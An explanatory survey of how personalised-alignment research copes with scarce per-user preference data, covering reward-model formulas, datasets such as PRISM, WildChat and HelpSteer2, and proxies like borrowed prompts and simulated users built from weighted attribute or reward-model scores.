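# Proxy datasets in personalised AI alignment when users' own preferences are missing

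## What is preference data about individual users, and why is there so little of it?

Personalised alignment is the attempt to make a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer each person as that person would want. It grew out of ordinary alignment, where developers train one model to give answers that people in general approve of. Both rely on data about what people like, mostly comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. For personalised alignment, developers also need to know who made each choice. *Individual preference data* means records of which response a particular, identifiable person preferred for a given prompt (the text that a user types to the model). Public collections of such records are few and small, so researchers often use a *proxy dataset*, which does not contain individual preference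 data but is used in its place.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In the standard method, developers first use the comparisons to build a reward model: a model that gives a response a score meant to predict how well people will like it. They then adjust the chatbot until its responses earn high scores. Something has to connect the scores to the choices, and it is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses to it, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. Then

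P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into a probability that one beats the other. Responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because the differences stay the same. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *When Personalization Meets Reality*).

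This formula has no term that represents an individual person. Suppose that a hundred people compare a short and a long answer to the same question, and sixty pick the short one. The best fit gives the short answer a lead of about 0.4 points, because σ(0.4) is roughly 0.6. The reward model is right about the group, but a chatbot that maximises the score will give everyone the short answer, including the forty people who wanted the long one. Developers often discard even the 60:40 split before training by reducing several people's votes to one majority label. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, call this kind of voting the de facto standard, and they express the preference it targets as an average over all users' individual preferences.

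Accounting for individual users takes only a small change in notation. The score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u is the user, and the same formula gives the probability that this user prefers y₁. Dong and colleagues describe several ways to do this, from a separate reward model for every user to a single model that receives the user's ID along with the prompt. All of them need data that records which user made each comparison. A population-wide model doesn't need this, because it is trained on everyone's preferences pooled together.

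### The four parts of a preference record

A record of individual preference has four parts. Here is an invented one:

- **User:** number 0417
- **Prompt:** "How often should I water a fern?"
- **Responses compared:** (A) two sentences; (B) a page with headings and a table of species
- **Judgement:** A preferred

A researcher can replace any of these lines. A persona, which is a written description such as "a beginner who dislikes detail", may replace user 0417. The question about ferns may be replaced by one that 0417 never asked, taken from a general instruction dataset, a collection of requests made to train or test models for everyone. A model may have been prompted to write the two responses in opposite styles. The verdict may come from a language-model judge, a language model that decides which response the described user would like better.

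Some datasets replace all four at once. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) released ELIP, which takes 100 questions from an existing collection and gives each one four answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its eight users are the eight combinations of three style preferences (expert or child-friendly, brief or detailed, friendly or impersonal). GPT-4o then chose an answer for each user and question, producing 800 preference records in the right format without any person expressing a preference.

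To see what such swaps cost, it helps to write down what a developer wants to know in the end, which is how well the model serves this user over all the things that this user asks:

V(u) = the average of r(x, y, u) over prompts x from D(u), where y is the model's response to u.

D(u) is the mix of prompts that user u would send. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) give almost the same target but draw the prompts from one pool shared by all users. The difference matters when people ask a chatbot different questions.

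Borrowed prompts change D(u). Even if the real user 0417 judged the answers, the average would be taken over other people's questions. A multi-objective dataset scores each response separately on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The researcher usually replaces r(x, y, u) with a weighted sum of those scores, and the weights represent the user. A persona changes u, because everyone who fits the description is now assumed to have the same tastes. A language-model judge keeps the description but changes r from what the user thinks to a model's guess at what the user would think. Studies often combine these substitutions, which also combines their errors.

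The compared responses limit which differences in r anyone can estimate, although V(u) itself uses only responses y from the model under test. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* on value-laden differences, such as whether someone in grief wants an answer that affirms their faith or a secular one. They sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained at least one response that leaned towards traditional values. When the researchers instead told a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

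They then trained models on both kinds of response set, trying to steer them towards each set of values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the originals about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the varied sets won roughly 70–90% of the time. A GPT-4o judge both picked the preferred responses and scored the outcome, so the experiment does not measure how satisfied any person would be. Because the judge stayed the same throughout, the experiment does isolate the effect of the candidate responses. If a religious user has only ever chosen between two secular answers, those choices do not show the preference that matters most to them.

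### Why the records are scarce

People often compare chatbot answers, and developers have paid for many comparisons. Data about individual preferences is scarce largely because these comparisons often aren't linked to the people who made them. When several people judge the same pair, majority voting removes that link. In other cases, one person makes each comparison, but the publisher doesn't identify them. Anthropic's widely used helpful-and-harmless dataset is an example. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, with nothing to show who made which. That is an average of nearly 1,500 per annotator, far more than any conversational dataset with identifiers offers for a typical person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, list missing annotator IDs among the gaps that led them to collect their own data.

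Collecting new preference data costs money. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £16,000 for 1,500 people in participant payments alone. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour. A well-funded laboratory can afford this, but getting enough data from each person is harder. Twenty comparisons from each of a thousand people are enough for a model of the whole population, but the comparisons for a model of one person must all come from that person, and few users will answer hundreds. Thonet and colleagues think it impractical to ask for that many, and they design their method for fewer than 100 questions per user. Xie and colleagues make a similar point about systems already in use, where a single user's interactions are often too few to learn from.

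Privacy concerns also limit how much data researchers can share about each person. Dong and colleagues mention two collections of Reddit and Twitter posts that could not be released for this reason. Removing names offers only partial protection. Names and email addresses were automatically removed from WildChat, a large public set of ChatGPT conversations, but later studies still found sensitive information in it, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The wording of prompts can also reveal who wrote them. *PromptPrint* (2026) treats prompting style as a soft biometric, a weak kind of fingerprint, and tests the idea on twenty prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. Researchers studying individual tastes would want at least about that many prompts per person.

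Companies hold the richest user histories. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) draws on logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identifies each user over time through account logins and cookies. The researchers could not release those logs, so they repeated their analyses on WildChat, a public dataset. Companies also keep preference labels private. LMSYS, the group behind the comparison site Chatbot Arena, cited an outside estimate in its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) that Meta had spent about 8 million (presumably dollars) on human preference data for its Llama 2 model. None of that data was available to others.

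### What exists

PRISM is the usual starting point. Over a month at the end of 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to 21 language models. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each tied to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. These scores can be converted into comparisons and also show how strongly someone prefers one answer, but they are noisier than a plain choice. The topics are less natural than the format, because the researchers asked each person for two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. They also told the models to limit answers to 50 words.

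In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought 530 of these people back two years later and added over 67,000 judgements linked to their original profiles.

Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built in light of their experiment on response sets, is larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four responses to each prompt, and in the opening turn a model wrote three of the four to differ from one another. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the rest and all later prompts. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so differences between their choices on those prompts cannot be due to having asked different things.

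The older Reddit TL;DR dataset contains hired labellers' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives its size as 92,000 comparisons, while Dong and colleagues list 179,000 samples, presumably because they count more of the release. The dataset includes annotator IDs, which Dong and colleagues used to study the five busiest workers. These are real people with long records, but the records are a doubtful guide to personal taste because the task was to apply a shared standard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explains that labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen for some pairs, and why, and that the researchers kept the labellers who agreed with them often enough.

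WildChat's users asked whatever they wanted, but the release contains only transcripts and metadata, with no choices between alternative answers. Users didn't need an account, so they can be told apart only by some browser details and a scrambled ("hashed") form of their IP address, the number of an internet connection. *WildChat* (2024) notes that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, and that the release does not link one user's conversations. People who share a network can also appear under the same address. To clean the later 4.8-million-conversation version, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed addresses that appeared in too many countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. The apparent heavy users, who would be the most useful for studying individuals, may well be offices, universities or other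 shared connections.

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes. Sources disagree about whether its data has usable user identifiers, and the answer depends on the release. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) states that anyone could take part without registration, so votes are not tied to accounts. However, the July 2023 release, with 33,000 conversations from over 13,000 users, includes an anonymised user ID. There is still little data on each user, since *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports individual rankings of models for just 115 active users.

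The 2025 release of 140,000 votes, by contrast, lists a session ID but no user ID among its key fields (LMArena, 2025; LMArena is the site's later name), so someone who returns the next day looks like a new user. A session normally belongs to one person pursuing one topic, and about 70% of votes are the first in their session.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used such votes to estimate how tastes vary across the population. They pooled releases from 2024 and 2025 and treated every vote as independent. They estimate that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table, even though the average user slightly favours one. To study personalisation, they had to draw artificial users from the estimated distribution of tastes. They note that this variation may partly reflect individual users' tastes shifting from vote to vote. Without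 identifiers, people with stable but different tastes can produce the same votes as people who are all alike but whose tastes keep changing, and only the first group would benefit from a model that stores their preferences.

Total size is therefore a poor guide to how useful a dataset is for personalisation. What counts is how much it holds about each person, and how sure one can be that it is one person:

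| Dataset | Amount per person | What links a person's records |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | uneven; the busiest annotators have long records | annotator ID |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | about 2.5 votes (mean) | anonymised user ID, no account |
| Arena, 2025 release | unknown | session ID only |
| WildChat-4.8M, after filtering | 1.4 conversations (mean), no comparisons | hashed IP address |
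| PRISM | 19 comparisons (median) | pseudonymous ID and survey profile |
| PRISM-X | about 128 judgements (mean) | link to the PRISM profile |
| Community Alignment | 67 comparisons (median) | annotator ID |

### Was it ever true that no such data exists?

Researchers often justify using proxies by saying that nothing better exists. In 2023 this was nearly true. The TL;DR dataset had annotator IDs, but it covered one narrow task and its labellers were trained towards agreement. Chatbot Arena's user IDs were available from July of that year, but with only two or three votes per user. Researchers who wanted to learn individual people's preferences across ordinary chatbot requests had almost no data to use, so inventing users was reasonable.

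As of 2026, some preference data about individual users is public, but it is limited. PRISM, public since 2024, and Community Alignment, public since 2025, both record what identifiable people chose in open-ended conversation. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2026 that few datasets have the features that personalised preference learning requires, and Dong and colleagues judged PRISM too small to model individual annotators well. Both large datasets come from paid participants, who worked partly on topics or prompts that researchers had set. None of the public collections above combines a long run of a person's own everyday requests with that person's own judgements of the answers. Studies that need this combination still have to use a proxy, but those that need only real people who disagree about chatbot answers can use existing data, and should explain why if they simulate users instead.

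## Can the prompts of a general dataset stand in for a user's requests?

The simplest proxy for individual preference data is a list of prompts. In prompt-only use, a researcher keeps a dataset's prompts, discards its responses and ratings, and has models write new answers. Prompts are easy to find in large numbers, but they don't show what the people who wrote them wanted in an answer, so the researcher has to add the preferences, often as a short written instruction. Such a test can show that a model follows style instructions on many subjects, but not that its answers suit any particular person.

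### How Amulet uses borrowed questions

*AMULET* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses only the prompts from existing datasets. Its method, Amulet, steers a model's answer towards a preference as the model generates it. The method requires no training, so the researchers needed data only for testing. They took questions from two general collections, HelpSteer and UltraChat; from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods; and from Personal Preference Eval, a set of everyday questions with invented users.

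| Source | Questions kept | What the researchers left out |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 1,236 | responses and their scores on five attributes |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | reference answers |
| UltraChat | 3,845 | responses and AI-written feedback on them |
| Personal Preference Eval | 548 | four user descriptions and four matching answers per question |

Personal Preference Eval loses the most. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024) built it to test personalisation in *Linear Alignment*, which counts 536 questions rather than 548. Each question comes with short descriptions of four people who might ask it and an answer written for each of them. In their test, a model read one description and had to pick the matching answer, so random guessing would score 25%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 66%, and 77% with the paper's steering method, also called Linear Alignment. GPT-4 scored 91%, but it had also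 written the answers and most of the descriptions, so its score partly reflects agreement with itself.

Instead of these descriptions, Zhang, Bai and colleagues used eight one-word preferences: creative, sycophantic (flattering), verbose, complex, formal, pleasant, concise and uplifting. They turned each into an instruction, such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible." They paired every preference with every question, giving 51,520 combinations for each model.

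### How the steering works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Amulet computes these probabilities twice, once from the question alone (π_base) and once with the instruction added (π₁). For a token a, the difference log π₁(a) − log π_base(a) is positive if the instruction made the token more likely and negative if less likely. Linear Alignment makes the same comparison and takes one step in the direction of the difference. Amulet takes dozens of smaller steps, with a penalty for moving too far from π₁, and calculates the result of each step directly with a formula.

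Amulet exaggerates whatever the instruction changed. With Zhang, Bai and colleagues' settings, 60 rounds multiply the difference in log-probability by about 5.6. If the instruction alone makes one word twice as likely relative to another, Amulet makes it nearly 50 times as likely.

The main results cover 64 settings: four models, four sets of questions and four of the preferences. Amulet had the highest average score in 75% of them and Linear Alignment in 20%. For the other four preferences, reported in an appendix, Amulet scored highest in 58% of settings, so it came first in 85 of 128 overall. One of the largest gains came from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with the "creative" preference on Personal Preference Eval. The model scored 0.35 when given only the question, 0.36 with the instruction added, 0.46 with Linear Alignment and 0.62 with Amulet. Other models gained much less. For Qwen2-7B with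 the "verbose" preference, Amulet slightly lowered the average score, from 0.31 to 0.30.

### The argument for keeping only the questions

Zhang, Bai and colleagues use only the prompts because they consider this closer to real applications, where a model has to answer all sorts of questions in whatever way the user wants at that moment. They had difficulty finding a preference dataset that matched such open-ended preferences and could train a reward model for them. They therefore used the instruction-following score from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that scores several qualities separately.

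For the results to support a claim about personalisation, three things need to be true:

1. The questions resemble what users ask.
2. Users state what they want, so the model needs no record of their past choices.
3. The score shows whether the answer gave them what they stated.

### Do the questions resemble real requests?

Many prompts in general datasets can stand in for a user's requests. HelpSteer has a question about looking after a car battery, and UltraChat has one about avoiding scams while travelling. TruthfulQA is less suitable because its questions are designed to catch a model out, such as "What happens if you give a man enough rope?" People do ask chatbots odd things, but few users regularly send questions of this kind.

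People wrote only a small part of Personal Preference Eval. Gao and colleagues started from 60 real queries, had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, and then removed near-duplicates. Even if all 60 originals survived, GPT-4 wrote at least 476 of the final 536. The Amulet study narrows the range of requests further by concentrating on single-sentence questions from HelpSteer and filtering UltraChat in a similar way, which leaves out longer requests such as a pasted email with instructions for rewriting it.

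Results vary between sets of questions, so a loose match to the user's requests may not be enough. With Llama-3.1-8B and a preference for concise answers, Amulet led Linear Alignment by 0.14 on Personal Preference Eval but by only 0.03 on TruthfulQA. With Mistral-7B and the same preference, Linear Alignment scored higher on TruthfulQA (0.51 to 0.49), and the two scores were reversed on UltraChat. The better method for a user can therefore depend on D(u), the mix of prompts that the user sends.

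### Following an instruction and fitting a person

Zhang, Bai and colleagues contrast their setting, where users say what they like, with recommendation systems, which have to infer it. Their setting is a reasonable model of someone who types "keep it short", and no history is needed then because the user has already given the instruction.

The Amulet study also replaces the user with an instruction. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) defines the goal of personalised alignment as a policy π*(y | x, u), the best way of choosing a response y to prompt x for user u. Amulet tests π(y | x, p), where p is the instruction, so it treats everyone who gives the same instruction alike. The two goals are the same only if p contains everything about the user that matters for that prompt.

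Users differ in how much of a quality they want, and p leaves this out. Someone who asks for a concise answer may want three sentences or a single word, but "as much as possible" always implies the shortest. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), each simulated user has a preferred level from 1 to 5 for qualities such as technical vocabulary. The language-model judge has instructions to reward a response for matching that level and an explicit warning against rewarding the maximum, so a user who wants level 2 should be unhappy with a 5.

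In an example from the Amulet paper, Llama-3.1-8B, steered with the "verbose" instruction, began its advice on travel scams by addressing "peripatetic individuals" and later described an "incessant and unwavelmable task". "Unwavelmable" isn't a word. The answer is verbose, but a traveller who wanted a longer answer probably wanted more advice.

People also don't restate all their preferences with every question, so a model that remembers earlier remarks has to decide which of them apply. *PACIFIC* (2026) tests this with 200 multiple-choice questions per condition, using preferences that the user expressed in other contexts. Accuracy was 46% with no preferences, 68% with a mixed collection, and 83% when the researchers selected preferences that reflected the same personality trait as the question. Selecting relevant preferences thus accounted for 15 of the 37 percentage points gained. Amulet's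 design doesn't test this selection because it supplies only one preference, which always applies.

Tests with people can also mix up the two goals. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method that learns from a user's choices between answers or images. In its evaluation, some participants role-played a persona, while others followed their own tastes. According to the paper, the second condition is harder for the method because individuals vary more. Only the participants who followed their own tastes show whether the method fits a person, since the role-players were following a written description.

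### Does the score show that the user got what they asked for?

ArmoRM's score depends on the stated preference. Llama-3.1-8B's unsteered answers to the Personal Preference Eval questions score 0.35 when the preference is "creative" and 0.50 when it is "formal", although Llama saw neither instruction. The score is therefore a sensible choice for comparing methods on the same preference. However, it estimates how well an answer follows the instruction, and no users who wanted creative answers confirmed that those scoring 0.62 were better than those scoring 0.46.

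Zhang, Bai and colleagues also checked their results by having GPT-4o compare pairs of answers. Amulet won most of these comparisons too, which makes it less likely that its lead is a quirk of ArmoRM. But they asked GPT-4o for "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". This is an odd standard for personalisation, because someone with unusual taste should sometimes get an answer that most people would reject. They also told GPT-4o to prefer answers without unnecessary details, which is awkward when the preference is "verbose". Amulet did better on "concise" than on "verbose" according to ArmoRM, but the reverse was true according to GPT-4o.

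Following a user's preference can also make an answer less accurate. The paper presents Amulet's reply to the question about the rope as a good example of concision. It describes giving a man the means to hang himself as "a serious and potentially life-threatening situation", and misses that the saying is about people ruining themselves when left to act freely. Linear Alignment's longer reply explains the idiom correctly. The researchers had dropped TruthfulQA's reference answers, so their scores don't measure whether replies are correct.

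### What is lost when anyone can ask anything

The Amulet study pairs every preference with every question, so prompts and users are statistically independent, and knowing the question reveals nothing about the preference. In ordinary use, the prompts people write depend on who they are, and the probability of meeting user u with prompt x is P(u) × P(x | u). An independent design replaces P(x | u) with P(x), which treats all users as equally likely to ask a given question.

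Assigning prompts to users at random removes the information a prompt carries about the person asking. Suppose half of an assistant's users are new to programming and want plain language, and these beginners make up 90% of the people who ask what a loop is. A plain-language explanation then suits 90% of those who ask. If a researcher assigns the question to users at random, the same explanation suits only half of them, and a model gets no credit for learning to use the question as a clue about the user.

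Choosing prompts independently of the user also changes how much each kind of question counts. A user might want short answers about code and long ones about health, and ask about code nine times out of ten. An assistant that is always brief would give the right length of answer to 90% of this user's requests, but to only 50% of the prompts in a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds.

The second example assumes that one person's taste varies with the subject. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) offers some evidence for this, with examples from PRISM and the Reddit summarisation data. One person preferred a list of steps when asking about lasagne, but flowing prose when asking for last-minute study tips. Each example rests on a single choice per subject, so the difference could be noise, or the person may have liked the content of one answer better. The *EXACT* method nevertheless assumes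 that taste varies in this way. It works out which attributes, such as "concise" or "empathetic", best explain each of a user's past choices. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar old one and applies the attributes that mattered there. A test that gives each simulated user one fixed preference could never show an advantage for such a method.

Some researchers deliberately make prompts independent of users. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) invented 1,586 people and matched them at random with 3,868 prompts from PRISM. PRISM links each prompt to its writer, but the researchers broke that link because they worried that a model trained on the real pairings would learn which demographic group asks about a topic most and then give everyone that group's opinion. They also wanted to test the whole range of opinions on each question and encourage models to ask users what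 they think.

The worry is justified because, in the loop example, a model that relies on the clue gives too simple an explanation to the 10% who already know how to program. A similar guess does more harm when the topic is immigration and the clue points to a religion or an ethnic group. Random pairing is a good way to find out how a model treats people who don't match the typical asker.

Using shared prompts is a poor way to estimate how well a model will serve its users, because it removes both the useful and the harmful parts of the link between people and topics. Castricato and colleagues also kept only questions that GPT-4 considered controversial, so their prompts are weak evidence about everyday requests. A study with real participants can use both shared prompts and prompts that the participants write, as Community Alignment does. The participants' own prompts show how much the differences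 between participants matter in use.

### Do factual questions leave room for preference?

Everyone should get the same facts in answer to a TruthfulQA question, but the presentation can still be personalised. People can want a correct answer with or without background, examples or technical terms. Adapting the presentation to these preferences risks changing the facts as well.

In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a user's preference to a question can make a model answer it wrongly. Their test, PERG, has 7,208 multiple-choice questions, including 817 from TruthfulQA. Each is paired with a preference that should not change the correct choice, such as a liking for cultural context. Their main measure, the breakage rate, is the percentage of a model's correct answers that become wrong when the preference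 is added. It ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 26% for Mistral-7B. In one case, a model first answered that spiritual possession isn't real. When told that the user liked context and background, it discussed the beliefs of various cultures and then chose the answer that people can be possessed by evil spirits.

The researchers also gave the model five preferences at a time that were irrelevant to the question, including one for vegan skincare. On TruthfulQA, these broke 12.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers, compared with 11.8% for a single relevant preference. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 3.5% and 3.1%, but for Mistral-7B the relevant preference broke more correct answers (20.5% against 15.5%). Much of the breakage therefore seems to come from adding any personal remarks to the prompt, whether or not they are relevant.

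Breakage also counts only the correct answers lost when a preference is added. The gains can be worked out from Okite and colleagues' figures for how far the sets of correctly answered questions overlap with and without a preference. Over the whole test, the preference made 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers wrong, but it corrected almost as many wrong ones, so accuracy hardly changed. Mistral-7B lost 26% of its correct answers and gained about half as many. For the stronger models, PERG mostly reveals unstable answers, with a small overall loss of accuracy. That instability still matters to a user who gets a wrong answer because of an unrelated remark about skincare.

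Strong models had little trouble following the preferences. On questions it could already answer, GPT-4.1 failed to follow a relevant preference in only 0.6% of cases, as judged by a smaller OpenAI model. Factual questions with a stated style are therefore an easy test of whether such a model follows preferences. The remaining errors are mostly factual, and a score that measures only preference-following will miss them.

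The same study suggests that content and presentation can often be handled separately. The researchers had a model answer the question without seeing the preference, then edit the answer to suit the user. On TruthfulQA, this cut Llama-3.3-70B's breakage from 3.1% to 0.7%. A researcher who borrows factual questions can also keep the answer key and report accuracy next to the preference score. In *TriAlign* (2026), the model similarly answers for a user from a named social group, and an evaluator checks the conclusion against the known correct answer.

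Keeping the answer key doesn't help with preferences about content. One question in Personal Preference Eval is which phone brand is best, and a good answer for someone with little money differs from a good answer for a keen photographer. The style preferences "concise" and "uplifting" don't capture that difference, although the user descriptions that came with the dataset could have.

### Do researchers still use prompts this way?

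Researchers do use general prompts this way, and the Amulet set-up has become a template. *CoSteer* (2025, revised February 2026) describes a way for a small model on the user's own device to steer a larger one in the cloud, so that private information stays on the device. Four of its eight tests use the same four sources as Amulet, with 200 questions from each, four of the same preferences and ArmoRM as the scorer. The paper describes these datasets as requiring answers "aligned with explicitly stated user preferences". That is true of the tests, but HelpSteer, TruthfulQA and UltraChat contain no such preferences. The Amulet researchers added them, and a reader who first meets the datasets in *CoSteer* could easily mistake them for personalisation data. The paper's other four tests do supply personal context, such as user profiles or samples of a person's earlier writing.

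Using only a dataset's prompts raises fewer problems outside personalisation. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) collects 31,398 prompts from five sources, generates new responses with three models, and uses ArmoRM to label the better and worse ones. It aims to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless in general, so it does not need data about individual users, although the result still depends on the quality of ArmoRM's labels.

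Within personalisation, some researchers now use records of real people's choices instead of borrowed prompts, as Yu and colleagues did when they tested *EXACT*.

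## Can ratings on several attributes be turned into simulated users?

The Amulet study kept HelpSteer's questions and discarded its scores, but the scores in a multi-objective dataset can also supply the missing preferences. A researcher can simulate any number of users by weighting the scored qualities differently for each one, so that one user mostly wants correct answers and another mostly wants short ones. The researcher then knows each user's tastes exactly. But these users can disagree only where the scores conflict, and their tastes may not match those of any real person.

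### Who gave the scores

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three annotators scored each response. A high score for complexity or verbosity means that the response is complex or verbose, which a reader may or may not want.

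*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger dataset, with 63,967 prompts and four responses to each. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether it admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. As a check, three students compared 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other, and with the majority of the three 69% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%, because a tie was also an option. GPT-4 is thus a reasonable substitute for the students' shared view, but its scores don't show how one student's taste differs from another's.

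### From scores to a user

The usual method gives each user u a list of weights and adds up the weighted scores:

r(x, y, u) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_K s_K(x, y)

Here s₁ to s_K are the response's scores on K attributes, and w₁ to w_K are weights for how much the user cares about each one. The weights are usually zero or positive and add up to 1. The user prefers whichever response has the higher total. To make users less predictable, a researcher can put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula instead.

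In a simple example with two attributes, helpfulness and concision are each scored from 0 to 4, and a user puts weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on concision.

- **Response A** scores (4, 1), so its total is 4w + (1 − w) = 1 + 3w.
- **Response B** scores (3, 3), so its total is 3 for every user.

The user prefers A only if 1 + 3w is greater than 3, so w must exceed 2/3. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a third of users prefer A and the rest prefer B. A personalised model can do better here than a population-wide one, which has to predict the same choice for everyone.

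If C scores (4, 3) and D scores (3, 2), their totals are 3 + w and 2 + w, so C wins by one point whatever the value of w. Every simulated user would choose C, and a population-wide model could predict all their choices.

HelpSteer2 has no score for concision. A researcher can create one by reversing the verbosity scale, but this step is easy to leave out. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for training personalised reward models on 100 simulated HelpSteer2 users. As the paper describes it, each user's weights are positive and apply to the five attributes without reversing any of them. A user with a large weight on verbosity therefore wants long answers, and no user likes an answer for being short.

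### How much room correlated attributes leave

Pairs like C and D are common when two attributes tend to rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues measured this in HelpSteer2:

| Attribute | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
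| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. (On the agreement measure κ, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.)

These correlations imply rough rates of disagreement between attributes. If the score differences between two responses follow a bell curve, two attributes with correlation ρ rank the responses in opposite orders with probability arccos(ρ)/π. For helpfulness and correctness this gives 11%, so a user who cares only about helpfulness and one who cares only about correctness would make the same choice about nine times out of ten. The rate is 33% for helpfulness and coherence, 44% for helpfulness and complexity, and 48% for helpfulness and verbosity. These are approximations, because the real scores do not follow a bell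 curve and the correlations cover all responses, not differences between two answers to the same prompt.

Helpfulness scores vary more than verbosity scores, so they influence the total more even when the weights are equal. For a user who weights the two equally, the table's figures imply a correlation of 0.87 between the total and helpfulness alone. By the same formula, this user disagrees with a user who values only helpfulness on only about 17% of pairs. Simulated HelpSteer2 users differ substantially only if some put most of their weight on verbosity or complexity.

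Simulated users built from UltraFeedback's four attributes would probably disagree less, because all four are forms of quality. For example, a response that invents a fact loses points for truthfulness and is usually less helpful too.

### Reward models in place of attributes

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) wanted to simulate users whose tastes were harder to describe than "likes short answers". They pooled 37,919 prompts from general datasets, including the original HelpSteer, removed the longest and drew 10,402 at random. Eight strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, each answered every prompt. Most preference datasets pair a good answer with a bad one, and nearly everyone prefers the good one. The researchers expected people to disagree more when choosing among eight good answers.

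Ten publicly available reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each model, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the models' scores. The formula is the same as before, with reward models in place of attributes.

The researchers drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how evenly the weights are spread. A large α gives every reward model nearly the same weight, so users are nearly alike, while a small α puts most of a user's weight on one or two reward models.

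The way to draw such weights shows why. Each reward model gets a random number between 0 and 1, which is raised to the power 1/α, and each result is then divided by the total. (The exact procedure includes another random factor, which matters little when α is small.) Suppose the two highest numbers are 0.99 and 0.98. With α = 0.1, the power is 10, and the first reward model gets only about 1.1 times as much weight as the second. With α = 0.001, the power is 1,000, and the first gets about 25,000 times as much.

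Zollo and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used 0.05 for their main experiments. They warned that users cluster tightly around the ten reward models if α is too low, and saw this happen at 0.01. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, nevertheless chose 0.001 in order to get "stronger preference bias". The Dirichlet formula gives the share of users who follow a single reward model almost completely:

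| α | Users with over 99% of their weight on one of ten reward models | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96% | Zhao and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| 0.01 | 66% | Zollo and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| 0.05 | 13% | Zollo and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 2% | Zollo and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |

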